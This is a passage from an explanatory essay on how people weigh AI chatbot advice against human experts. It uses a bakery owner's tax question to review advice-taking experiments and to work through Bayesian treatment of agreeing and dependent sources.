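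Swider tested three possible reasons for the accountant's advantage. Participants thought the accountant knew more about tax, was more committed to keeping Alex's tax bill down, and cared more about Alex's wellbeing. He estimated that the belief about expertise added about 0.38 points to expected reliance and the belief about commitment added about 0.35. The belief about caring had no detectable effect, although participants saw the largest difference between the two advisers there. These estimates are less certain than the accountant's overall advantage, because they come from correlations between ratings, whereas the overall advantage came from random assignment.

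A tax official shares only some of these advantages. The bakery owner may well credit the official with expertise, but she has little reason to think that the tax office wants to keep her bill low, so she might rely on an official less than on an accountant. But a yes from the official could be more convincing, because the official has no motive to please her. Swider's study can't settle this. Its participants also predicted what a fictional taxpayer would do, which may differ from what they would do with their own returns.

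Fu and Hanaki of Osaka University measured reliance more directly in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (2024, revised February 2026). They had students read 30 Japanese news articles, some written by a person, some by an early AI model, and the rest a mixture. Students estimated what percentage of each article was human-written, saw someone else's estimate, and revised their own. The researchers paid them for accuracy.

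In sessions held in 2023 and 2024, the average weight of advice was 0.592 when the estimate came from ChatGPT and 0.326 when it came from another student. In 2025 the researchers repeated the ChatGPT sessions and added advice from 11 linguists. The average weight was 0.505 for ChatGPT and 0.551 for the linguists. The linguists' advice therefore got more weight than ChatGPT's did in 2025, but less than ChatGPT's had in the earlier sessions.

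The 2025 comparison is the better one because both groups took part in the same year under the same procedure. The result contradicted Fu and Hanaki's prediction, which they had based partly on a 2025 study by Shekar and colleagues in which people trusted language models' answers more than human experts'. Fu and Hanaki suggest that students' beliefs about AI had changed between the two rounds. This is possible, but when asked directly whether AI or humans would do better at the task, students in the two rounds of ChatGPT sessions did not give significantly different answers. The later students also used ChatGPT more often in daily life, so familiarity doesn't explain the lower weight in any simple way.

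### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who the human was. AI advice usually has more influence than advice from an ordinary person, but this advantage shrinks or reverses when the human is an expert.

| Study | Human adviser | Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, photograph | Earlier participants | Weight of advice | 0.45 | 0.30 |
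| Fu and Hanaki, 2023–24 | Other students | Weight of advice | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Fu and Hanaki, 2025 | Linguists | Weight of advice | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Zhang, answers without reasons | Unnamed "expert" | Weight of advice | 0.33 | 0.30 (not a significant difference) |
| Swider | Accountant | Expected reliance, 0–10 | 6.94 | 7.52 |

Older work on doctors fits this pattern. Logg and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which people who imagined themselves as patients were more likely to follow a recommendation to have an operation if it came from a doctor than if it came from a computer. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2022 study by Larkin and colleagues in which people updated their decisions more after advice from human experts than from AI, in both medicine and finance. None of these experiments used a government official. A tax official is presumably closer to an accountant than to a fellow student. The bakery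 owner would therefore probably give the official at least as much weight as the chatbot if she heard from only one of them and both spoke equally plainly, but in her case the official said "generally" and the chatbot didn't.

Studies also differ in what they ask people to do. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divide about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many shift towards the algorithm when they learn more about it, though many others don't change their choice. These choices are a poor guide to how people respond to advice already on the screen. Confidence ratings can mislead too, since most people in the 2015 studies who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

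In the label experiments everyone received identical advice, but in Osaka the advice really came from ChatGPT, students and linguists, so readers could respond to its content as well as its source. Differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain the result, though. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ChatGPT's estimates averaged 0.721 and the students' 0.719. The linguists averaged only 0.692, perhaps because nobody paid them for accuracy, yet students gave their advice far more weight than other students' advice. The linguists' title seems to have mattered more than the quality of their advice.

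The kind of task also matters, as the sarcasm results show. Fu and Hanaki cite earlier work in which people resisted algorithms more on questions that seemed subjective. Tax questions are hard to classify this way. A filing deadline is a fact anyone can look up, but whether a particular kitchen qualifies can feel like a matter of judgment, and people may prefer a human for that.

AI systems and people's beliefs about them are changing, so the exact weights from these studies may not hold for someone who asks a chatbot today. Zhang's students saw advice from GPT-3.5 and the Osaka students saw advice from GPT-4, both much weaker than current models. The finding that people use a source more when they think it suits the task seems more likely to hold, since it appeared in both Vodrahalli and colleagues' main experiments and the Osaka study.

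### The right weight

None of this shows whether people give AI too much weight or too little. That depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person taking the advice. For estimates on a number scale, there is a standard formula for the best weight when neither side leans consistently high or low and their errors are independent:

best weight = (own typical error)² / [(own typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

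Suppose the bakery owner's guesses about her monthly deduction are typically wrong by $40 and the chatbot's by $20. The best weight for the chatbot's answer, calculated from the squared errors, is 1,600 / (1,600 + 400), or 0.8. If she guesses $100 and the chatbot's answer is $200, her best estimate is $180. If their errors were the same size, the weight would be 0.5 and she would split the difference. The calculation would change if they tended to make the same errors.

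The Osaka students' first estimates were about as accurate as the advice they saw, at roughly 0.70 to 0.71. Putting their average errors into the formula gives a best weight of about 0.53 for ChatGPT and 0.51 for other students. This rough calculation suggests that the students' weights for ChatGPT, 0.59 and later 0.51, were reasonable. Their clearer mistake was giving other students only 0.33. A preference for AI over humans can therefore come from undervaluing the humans rather than trusting the AI too much.

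Yes-or-no questions work differently, because there is no way to move part of the way to a yes. Before seeing advice, the dermatologists were right about 68% of the time, and the AI model was right 83% of the time. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in about 70% of their disagreements:

(0.83 × 0.32) / (0.83 × 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.17) ≈ 0.70

A dermatologist who knew only these averages should therefore have switched every time, despite being only 70% sure of the new answer. Doctors could do better still by keeping their own answer when they had unusually good grounds for it. In the experiment, their final accuracy was 74%, well below that of the advice. The shortfall was the same when the advice was labelled "human", so they were underusing good advice in general.

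People can also give AI advice a sensible weight on average but apply it badly from question to question. Zhang's students in the "chatbot" group moved their probability for the recommended answer 37% of the way to certainty on average. They scored 0.673 on his measure of error, where lower is better. Moving exactly 37% of the way on every question would have reduced that to 0.588, and moving 61%, the best fixed amount in hindsight, would have reduced it to 0.556. Most of the gap between 0.673 and 0.556 therefore came from how the students varied the weight, not from its average. They tended either to ignore the advice or to accept it too completely, and often chose the wrong occasions for each. They overestimated the model's ability at elementary mathematics and underestimated it in ten other subjects. When they gave the model's answer less than a 10% chance of being right, it was right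 42% of the time.

Besides an AI's overall accuracy, the bakery owner would need to know how often it is right about deductions that depend on particular facts, and how often phone staff are right about the same cases. Swider cites conflicting assessments of ChatGPT's tax knowledge from 2023 and 2024, but models have improved so much since then that those assessments are weak evidence about the chatbot she is using.

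## What happens when people have both answers

By the end of the evening the bakery owner has the official's view, the chatbot's and her own. The single-adviser experiments don't show how much the official's view still influences her once she has also asked a chatbot.

### A weighted average of three views

Liu and Sinchaisri offer a simple rule for this situation in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. A person starts with an estimate, gets a recommendation from an adviser, may also consult an AI, and settles on a weighted average:

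final estimate = (own estimate + a × adviser's figure + b × AI's figure) / (1 + a + b)

The weights a and b stand for how precise the person believes the adviser and the AI to be, compared with their own estimate. The weight a is the square of the person's own typical error divided by the square of the adviser's, and b is the same ratio for the AI. If the person doesn't consult an AI, b is 0.

Suppose the bakery owner had asked how much she could deduct each month. She guesses $100, the official suggests $150 and the chatbot's answer is $200. If she believes all three are equally reliable, a and b are both 1, and she settles on (100 + 150 + 200) / 3, or $150. If she believes the chatbot's typical error is half the size of hers, b rises to 4 and she settles on (100 + 150 + 800) / 6, or $175. Without the chatbot, she would have given the official half the weight and settled on $125. Consulting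 the chatbot cuts the official's share to a third if she trusts all three equally, and to a sixth if she trusts the chatbot more, even though her opinion of the official hasn't changed.

The official could lose still more influence if the bakery owner thinks the chatbot knows her circumstances. In an extension of the model, part of a person's uncertainty is about facts specific to them, which they believe the AI can take into account and the adviser can't. If half of the bakery owner's uncertainty is of this kind, and she otherwise trusts all three equally, the official's share falls from 33% to 18% and the chatbot's rises from 33% to 45%. She might well believe the chatbot knows her circumstances if she has been asking it about her business for months, since the official never saw her accounts. The weights depend only on her beliefs, so they would shift even if the chatbot ignored everything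 she had told it before.

The rule also assumes that she treats the official's errors and the chatbot's as unrelated. It is a rule for numbers, so it has no direct equivalent for an answer of "generally" followed by an answer of "yes".

### The City Manager Game

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online experiment in which 69 people played a city manager as part of a university course. Participants forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant program, saw advice, and forecast again. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand but presented it as coming from the city's own "enterprise AI", an outside "personal AI" or a human expert.

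Each source appeared alone in two rounds. The table gives two measures. The first is the single weight that best fits all the forecasts, and large gaps affect it most. The second is the ordinary weight of advice, averaged across people.

| Source shown alone | Fitted weight (95% interval) | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
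| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI ranks first on one measure and last on the other. Neither ranking means much, because the intervals overlap heavily and none of the differences in the averaged measure was statistically significant. All participants also used the sources in the same order and on different tasks, so even a clear difference might have come from the tasks.

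In two more rounds, participants saw the enterprise AI and the personal AI together. The fitted weights were 0.35 on their own forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. Both advisers were AIs, so these rounds don't measure how people weigh a human against an AI.

They do allow a rough check on the rule. The rule predicts that participants would have kept about a quarter of the weight on their own forecast if they had trusted each AI as much as when it appeared alone. They kept about a third, which would fit the usual egocentric discounting, but with so few rounds it could also be chance.

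### Adding a second opinion

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) showed people a human's answer next to an AI's. In the first of their three experiments, 428 people in the US judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the AI's answers, which were correct for 15 of the reviews. Some also saw the answers of another online worker, who had judged the reviews without seeing the AI's answers. The researchers picked workers who had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews. Participants judged each review only once, after seeing the advice.

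A second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Even when the second opinion came from the workers who agreed with the AI most often, people followed the AI's wrong answers about 12 percentage points less often and rejected its right answers about 6 points more often. Accuracy didn't change significantly, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so people had more chances to reject a right answer than to avoid a wrong one. If both effects stayed the same size, a second opinion like this would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

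Lu and colleagues also modelled participants' decisions on individual reviews. Their estimates imply the following chances that a typical participant would follow the AI on a typical review when the second opinions came from the workers who agreed with the AI most often.

| Second opinion | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| Agrees with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Disagrees with the AI | 67% | 55% |

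Disagreement lowered reliance sharply, but agreement did not raise it. When the AI was wrong, people followed it less often if the worker agreed with it than if they saw no second opinion at all. (When it was right, the small drop from 87% to 83% was not statistically significant.)

This is odd, and Lu and colleagues suggest that people may use the overall level of agreement as a rough guide to the AI's accuracy. Someone who has seen a worker contradict the AI on several reviews may trust it less on the next one, even if the worker agrees this time. The bakery owner asks only one question, so she has no earlier disagreements to lower her trust. Also, people who saw only the AI already followed it most of the time, so agreement had little room to increase reliance. Agreement could still have made people more confident, but the published confidence ratings average cases of agreement and disagreement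 together, so they don't show whether it did. Confidence in correct answers was highest in the group whose second opinions agreed with the AI least often. That group also spent longer on each review than people who saw only the AI, so the disagreements may have made them think harder.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers attributed the same second opinions either to another worker or to another AI. The stated source made no significant difference to how much people relied on the main AI. This result probably doesn't extend to tax officials, because an anonymous worker has no special standing, and the Osaka students gave linguists far more weight than they gave other students.

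The third experiment is closer to the bakery owner's situation, because some of its 336 participants could choose whether to see a second opinion. Most of those given the choice never asked for one. The researchers took the 31 people who asked at least once and whose second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, and matched them with similar people who had no such option. Those who asked followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% in the matched group, and they did not reject significantly more of its right answers. This is encouraging, but the groups are small, and people who choose to ask may differ from the others in ways that matching can't account for.

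Researchers have since tested other combinations, including Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of several AIs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) examines an AI that combines an assessment of an image with an assessment of listed attributes. People rejected its wrong advice 46.5% of the time when the two assessments differed, but 31.2% when they matched. The AI was right in 75% of cases either way, so a match did not indicate greater accuracy. It isn't clear that the match itself reassured people, because showing them the separate assessments did not help them more when the assessments differed than when they matched.

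Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, gave the same people advice from both kinds of source, though never on the same question. In their second experiment, 514 people estimated the number of people in ten photographs. The advice was labelled as an algorithm's for five photographs and as the average guess of 5,000 people for the other five. Participants moved their estimates about 7 percentage points further toward the advice labelled as an algorithm's, and the harder photographs accounted for this difference. So people still preferred algorithms to ordinary people when they received advice from both, but the experiment didn't test how they would resolve a conflict between the two.

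Outside the laboratory, someone with conflicting answers can ask more questions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports that people who had consulted both an AI and a doctor seldom found that the two disagreed. When they did, few sided with the AI. Most asked for clarification, reinterpreted the AI's answer in light of the doctor's explanation, or saw another doctor. An experiment that allows only a final answer would miss these responses. The bakery owner might have rung the tax office again if the chatbot had told her no. She has less reason to ring after a yes, particularly since people in the self-diagnosis study who saw the AI and the doctor as agreeing also tended to trust the doctor more.

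### The order of the answers

Under the weighted-average rule, the bakery owner reaches the same result whether she hears from the official or the chatbot first. The order may affect real people, but the City Manager Game couldn't test this because its sequence was fixed.

Earlier research has found that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to make their own assessment first, so a study's results can depend on when it shows the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with several steps and 4 showed the advice alongside the task (some did both). The bakery owner falls between having her own assessment and having none, because her first answer was mostly the official's.

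The order in which a professional consults an AI also affects how much others trust the result. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions, the doctor used no AI. In others, an AI highlighted features in images of the eye, and sometimes it also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

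In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with the highlighting and 5.00 with the suggested diagnosis. Many participants worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and some said they would prefer the doctor to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The researchers tested this preference in a second experiment with 570 people.

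| What the AI provided | Doctor saw it together with the images | Doctor made an assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| Suggested diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.35 |

Trust without any AI was 5.17, so a suggested diagnosis reduced trust only when the doctor saw it before forming an independent view. The timing had less effect on people's stated willingness to follow the doctor's advice, which rose from 5.38 to 5.67 when the doctor assessed the images first, but this increase was not statistically significant.

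The participants were mostly in their twenties and were imagining the visits. They received a single decision from the doctor and never learned whether the AI had agreed with it. Schaffernak and colleagues therefore provide direct evidence about trust in professionals who use AI, but only indirect evidence about people who collect two answers themselves. Their participants seem to have preferred two separate assessments to a pair in which one might have influenced the other. The official's answer to the bakery owner meets that standard because it came before the chatbot was involved. The chatbot's answer would be less separate if she had first told it what the official said.

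### How advisers respond to clients who check

Advisers may also change their advice if they expect clients to consult an AI. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the adviser wants the client's final estimate to land on a target, which might be the truth or might be whatever suits the adviser's institution. The adviser can predict what the AI will recommend but doesn't know whether the client will ask it. If the client's own estimate is already on target, the best recommendation is:

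recommendation = target + k × (target − AI's figure)

k = (1 + 1/a) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

Here p is the chance that the client consults the AI, and t = b / (1 + a) is the AI's influence relative to the combined influence of the adviser and the client's own view. k measures how far the adviser leans away from the AI's figure.

Suppose that the official and the bakery owner both think $150 is right, the chatbot's figure will be $200, and she gives equal weight to her own figure, the official's and the chatbot's. If the official is certain she will ask the chatbot, k is 1 and the official should recommend $100, because the average of 150, 100 and 200 is 150. If there is a 50% chance she will ask, k is about 0.31 and the best recommendation is about $135. She then ends up at about $142 if she doesn't ask and $162 if she does, because no single recommendation would bring her to $150 in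 both cases.

Someone who takes such a recommendation at face value will misread it. The bakery owner would see a $65 gap between the two answers, although the official actually disagreed with the chatbot by only $50. If she never consulted the chatbot, she would follow a figure that the official didn't believe. The distortion grows as clients become more likely to consult an AI. It is largest when they trust the AI moderately, because advisers don't need to offset an AI with little influence and can't offset one with overwhelming influence.

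A phone official probably wouldn't do this arithmetic. The model better describes a company designing a recommendation system, though an official could do something looser in conversation. An official who expects callers to get an overconfident yes from a chatbot might stress "generally" more than the official's own doubts justify. This is speculation, and Liu and Sinchaisri did not test it.

The researchers tested a crude form of offsetting in the City Manager Game. In some rounds, they set the enterprise AI's and the personal AI's advice equally far from the right answer but on opposite sides, so a participant who averaged the two would have made no error. The average error was 24.9 with this advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice, but the difference was uncertain enough that offsetting may not have helped. Participants probably still made errors partly because they also used their own forecasts.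 The researchers could set the advice this way only because they knew the right answer, which an adviser often doesn't.

In other rounds, participants could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed in a code before time ran out. They got the advice in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and in 20% with the longest code and shortest time limit. Over the ten rounds, 20 of the 69 people never got it and three got it every time. An adviser to such a group would find it hard to guess who will consult an AI, and would be wrong to assume that everyone is equally likely to.

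In the model, the adviser's difficulty disappears if the client says whether she has consulted an AI. In practice, telling the adviser could strain the relationship. *Offended by the Algorithm*, by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira, reports four experiments on this, each with roughly 180 to 300 adults (summarized in Setionago 2026, *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships*). Participants in the first experiment had experience as advisers, and those in the other three imagined working in fields such as travel, finance and nutrition. All read about a client who had received their advice and also consulted someone or something else.

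In all four experiments, participants were less motivated to work with a client who had consulted an AI, and the effect was stronger than when the client had consulted another human adviser. They also judged the client less competent and less warm. The effect persisted even when the client had used the AI only for background information. By contrast, *Consulting multiple advisors*, an earlier paper by the same pair, Palmeira and Spassova, proposed that advisers are generally unconcerned when people consult others, with some exceptions.

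Monash University's *Revealed* reports the researchers' explanation that advisers consider AI far inferior to themselves and feel insulted by the comparison. In one scenario it describes, participants imagined spending an hour planning a client's trip to North America, only for the client to book through another travel agent, either human or AI. When the client came back months later to book another trip, participants were less willing to spend time on the client if the rival had been an AI. This client had done more than check advice, but advisers also reacted badly in one of the finance scenarios, where the client only sought a second opinion.

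Spassova advises clients, for now, not to tell their advisers that they have consulted an AI, especially if the relationship is new. That may protect the relationship, but an accountant who doesn't know about the chatbot can't point out that it overlooked the family breakfasts. Most of the participants were imagining the adviser's job, and real advisers may react less strongly to clients they know well. The bakery owner risks little by mentioning the chatbot to the tax office, because a different person will probably answer the next call.

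## How much agreement between two sources should count

The bakery owner can reasonably feel surer of the deduction after the chatbot's yes, because a matching second opinion usually justifies some extra confidence. Her trust is inflated only if it rises more than the agreement warrants, and probability theory gives a way to calculate how much is warranted. The accuracy figures below are illustrative. For simplicity, suppose at first that the official gave a plain yes, without the "generally".

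### Two independent answers

Suppose that before asking anyone, she thinks her kitchen has a 50% chance of qualifying. The official answers such questions correctly 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. Neither answer influences the other, and their mistakes are unrelated.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares how likely the two yeses would be if the kitchen qualified and if it didn't:

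- If the kitchen qualifies, both say yes only when both are right. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- If the kitchen doesn't qualify, both say yes only when both are wrong. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

Since the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, the probability that the kitchen qualifies is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06) = 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%. It was 70% after the phone call, so the chatbot's yes justifies an increase of about 20 percentage points.

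The starting probability matters a good deal. If only one home test kitchen in five qualifies, the same two yeses raise her estimate to only (0.2 × 0.56) / (0.2 × 0.56 + 0.8 × 0.06) = 70%.

### An AI that may have repeated the official

Suppose there is some chance, d, that the AI repeats the official's answer, perhaps because she told it what the official said. Otherwise it works out its own answer and is right 80% of the time, as before. She can't tell which happened.

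Take d = 0.5 and go back to even starting odds:

- If the kitchen qualifies, the official says yes with probability 0.7. The AI then says yes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, because it either repeats the official or has a good chance of reaching yes by itself. The chance of two yeses is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.
- If the kitchen doesn't qualify, the official says yes with probability 0.3. The AI then says yes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The chance of two yeses is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

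The probability that the kitchen qualifies is now 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.18), or about 78%. If d = 1, the AI always repeats the official, so the two chances are 0.7 × 1 and 0.3 × 1, and the probability stays at 70%.

This gives a benchmark for inflated trust. Someone who treats the AI as independent when d is 0.5 believes she has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the actual chance is 22%.

Unlike agreement, disagreement counts just as much when the AI may be repeating the official. If the official says yes and the AI says no, the chance of getting those two answers with d = 0 is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 if the kitchen qualifies and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 if it doesn't. The probability that it qualifies is therefore 0.14 / 0.38, or about 37%. With d = 0.5, both chances halve, to 0.07 and 0.12, and the probability is still 0.07 / 0.19, or about 37%. It doesn't change because an AI that was repeating the official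 would also have said yes, so a no must be the AI's own answer.

| Chance that the AI repeats the official (d) | Chance that it says yes after the official's yes | Probability the kitchen qualifies if the AI says yes | Probability the kitchen qualifies if the AI says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 83% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| 0.75 | 91% | 73% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | Cannot happen |

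At d = 0.5, a yes from the chatbot should raise her confidence by 8 points and a no should lower it by 33. A no has more effect because it is less likely.

The second column also shows why the rate of agreement can be a poor guide to an adviser's quality. According to *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, it is a good guide only if the adviser judges independently and doesn't share the biases of the person being advised. In the copying model, raising d from 0 to 0.5 increases how often the AI agrees with the official's yes from 62% to 81%, but lowers the AI's accuracy from 80% to 75%.

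### Where the model fails

The result about disagreement depends on perfect copying. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Barnett imagines a student who rolls a die before each question in a logic exam. He copies a reliable classmate's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He is right more often than not and sometimes disagrees with her, but anyone who has already seen her answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. An AI could similarly garble an official's answer. If it repeats the official half the time and reverses one in ten of the answers it repeats, a "no" from the AI leaves the probability at about 44%, rather than the 37% it would be with perfect copying.

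Another assumption in the model is that the AI is equally accurate on kitchens that qualify and kitchens that don't. An AI that leans towards yes might be right about 95% of the kitchens that qualify and 65% of those that don't, which still averages 80% if there are equal numbers of each. Even with no copying, a yes from this AI would raise the bakery owner's confidence that her kitchen qualifies to 86% instead of 90%. A no would lower it to 15%, because the AI rarely says no to a kitchen that qualifies.

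Two sources can also make the same mistake when neither has heard from the other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two groups of three analysts. Those in the first group separately study a firm's accounts, bank payments and suppliers, while those in the second all rely on one credit-rating report. Both groups might predict that the firm will default, but the first group's agreement is much better evidence. Bara proves that no method based only on what the sources report can reliably tell such cases apart. The bakery owner has the same problem, because two yeses look the same whether or not they come from one IRS booklet.

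A second reader of the same text still adds some evidence. Suppose that a booklet gives the right answer for 80% of kitchens like hers, the official reads it correctly 90% of the time, and the AI reads it correctly 95% of the time. If the official says yes, the probability that yes is the right answer is 74%. A yes from the AI as well raises it to just under 80%, because a misreading is then less likely. More readers could not raise it past 80%, since they would all repeat the booklet's mistakes, such as leaving out an exception for kitchens that a family also uses.

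Bara tested what happens when a system ignores this ceiling. The test used more than 20,000 calls to an AI model that reported on artificial documents. The system's uncertainty ranges contained the true value 94% of the time when it received one report on a document, but only 26% of the time when it received 32 reports on the same document and treated them as independent.

Dependence can occasionally make agreement more valuable. Suppose that in 100 questions the official is wrong about 30 and the AI about 20, but never about the same ones. They agree on the other 50 and are right about all of them. Barnett thinks milder cases are realistic, because people with complementary skills seldom make the same mistakes. An official who knows the tax office's procedures and an AI that has read many court decisions might complement each other in this way, if each knows something relevant that the other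 doesn't. So the most important figure is how often both are wrong about the same question.

### Whether a follower's agreement adds anything

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion gains nothing by polling them. Goldman thinks the same is true of a rumour heard from four people who all accepted it uncritically.

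His argument uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds. Applied to the bakery owner, who starts from even odds, it is:

odds that the kitchen qualifies = (chance of the official's yes if it qualifies / chance if it doesn't) × (chance that the AI then agrees if it qualifies / chance if it doesn't)

For independent sources, the odds that the shared answer is right are (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.8 / 0.2), or about 9.3 to 1, which is the 90% from before. For a blind follower, the second fraction is 1 / 1, so the odds stay at 0.7 / 0.3, or 70%. Goldman points out that the follower needn't be blind. If an AI goes along with the official 80% of the time, whether the official is right or wrong, the second fraction is 0.8 / 0.8, which is also 1. He calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". Its agreement adds no evidence, even though it sometimes disagrees, because it is no better than the official at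 telling truth from error.

A second source's agreement adds evidence only if that source is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second source may reach its answer independently, as a second eyewitness might. Or it may hear the first source's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after answering them.

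People often don't know whether two sources are independent, so it matters what they should assume. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people may treat one expert's opinion as independent of another's, which would let them simply count how many experts agree. Goldman disagreed, because experts in the same field so often share influences. Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, also finds it hard to imagine real cases of perfect independence, since weather forecasters use the same radar data and jurors hear the same evidence. Goldman's caution seems the better policy for tax questions, where so much advice comes from the same agency's pages.

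David Coady replied to Goldman in *When Experts Disagree* (2006), arguing that dependent opinions can sometimes carry extra weight and defending a qualified form of going by the numbers. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, in an argument described by Barnett. She distinguishes people who rely on a source critically from people who parrot it. If a student double-checks a classmate's answer before copying it, his agreement gives an outsider more reason to believe the answer. His agreement may also do this if he has only checked that she is generally good at logic, because his choice to copy her is evidence that she is. Lackey agrees that parroting adds nothing, but she attributes this to the irrationality of the person parroting, so she sees no need for a general principle that dependent opinions don't count.

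Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies anyone else. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, and one person judges by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say a chicken is male and the one person says it is female, the two answers are about equally likely to be right. The millions count as one opinion because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree.

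On Barnett's account, one opinion is completely dependent on another if it could have been predicted with certainty from the other. This explains much of what makes Lackey's examples persuasive. The student's decision to copy his classmate gives an outsider new information if the outsider doesn't know whether the student will judge her reliable, but it adds nothing if the outsider already knows that he trusts her. Predictability doesn't fully explain when agreement should count, since nobody could predict the die-rolling student's answers and they are still worthless. Goldman's test covers that case too, because the die is no more likely to produce a copy of the classmate's answer when she is right than when she is wrong.

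Mulligan describes a rule for degrees of confidence under which a person's confidence should change in proportion to the gap between what someone says and what the person expected to hear. In his example, a gambler is 80% sure that a horse will win. A colleague who uses the same method also says 80%, as the gambler expected, so his confidence doesn't change. Another colleague, who uses a different method, says 80% when the gambler had expected about 40%. If the gambler gives that colleague's insight a weight of 0.3, his confidence rises to 0.80 + 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.40), or 92%.

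Goldman, Lackey and Barnett all accept that a source can add evidence by checking an answer it has already heard. Barnett imagines a copier who catches half of his classmate's mistakes. Suppose the bakery owner's AI starts from the official's answer, catches half of the official's mistakes and never changes a right answer. Both then say yes with probability 0.7 if the kitchen qualifies and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 if it doesn't. Their agreement raises her confidence that it qualifies to 0.7 / 0.85, or about 82%, even though the AI started from the official's answer. If the AI also wrongly overturned one right answer in ten, the figure would be about 81%.

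A check adds support only if it could have rejected the answer. Barnett notes that someone who double-checks everything they copy but never changes any of it is no better than someone who copies blindly. If a chatbot produces a page of reasoning in support of an official's yes, the reasoning alone doesn't show whether the chatbot could have answered no.

### The effective number of sources

With more than two sources, it helps to ask how many independent ones they are worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked this out for numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If there are n equally accurate sources and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, then:

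effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Five sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent sources. Two such sources count as 2 / 1.6, or 1.25.

The formula comes from the error of an average. Suppose five advisers estimate the bakery owner's monthly deduction and each is typically wrong by $40, a squared error of 1,600. If their errors are independent, averaging divides the squared error by five, to 320, and the average is typically wrong by about $18. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the squared error of the average is 1,600 × 3.4 / 5 = 1,088, and the average is typically wrong by about $33. Since 1,600 / 1,088 is about 1.5, averaging these five advisers reduces the squared error about as much as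 averaging one and a half independent advisers would.

As the number of advisers, n, grows, the effective number of independent advisers approaches 1 / r, where r is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.6, no number of advisers is worth more than 1.7 independent ones. Even a weak correlation has a large effect when n is large. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a correlation of 0.1, at which 100 trials and 1,000 trials are both worth only about ten independent ones.

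Correlations of this size are common among human experts. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its page sales from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. The paper also lists correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and suggests that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. That may be too pessimistic, because these are correlations between experts' answers, whereas Clemen and Winkler analyse correlations between experts' errors. Perfect forecasters would give perfectly correlated answers because they were all correct.

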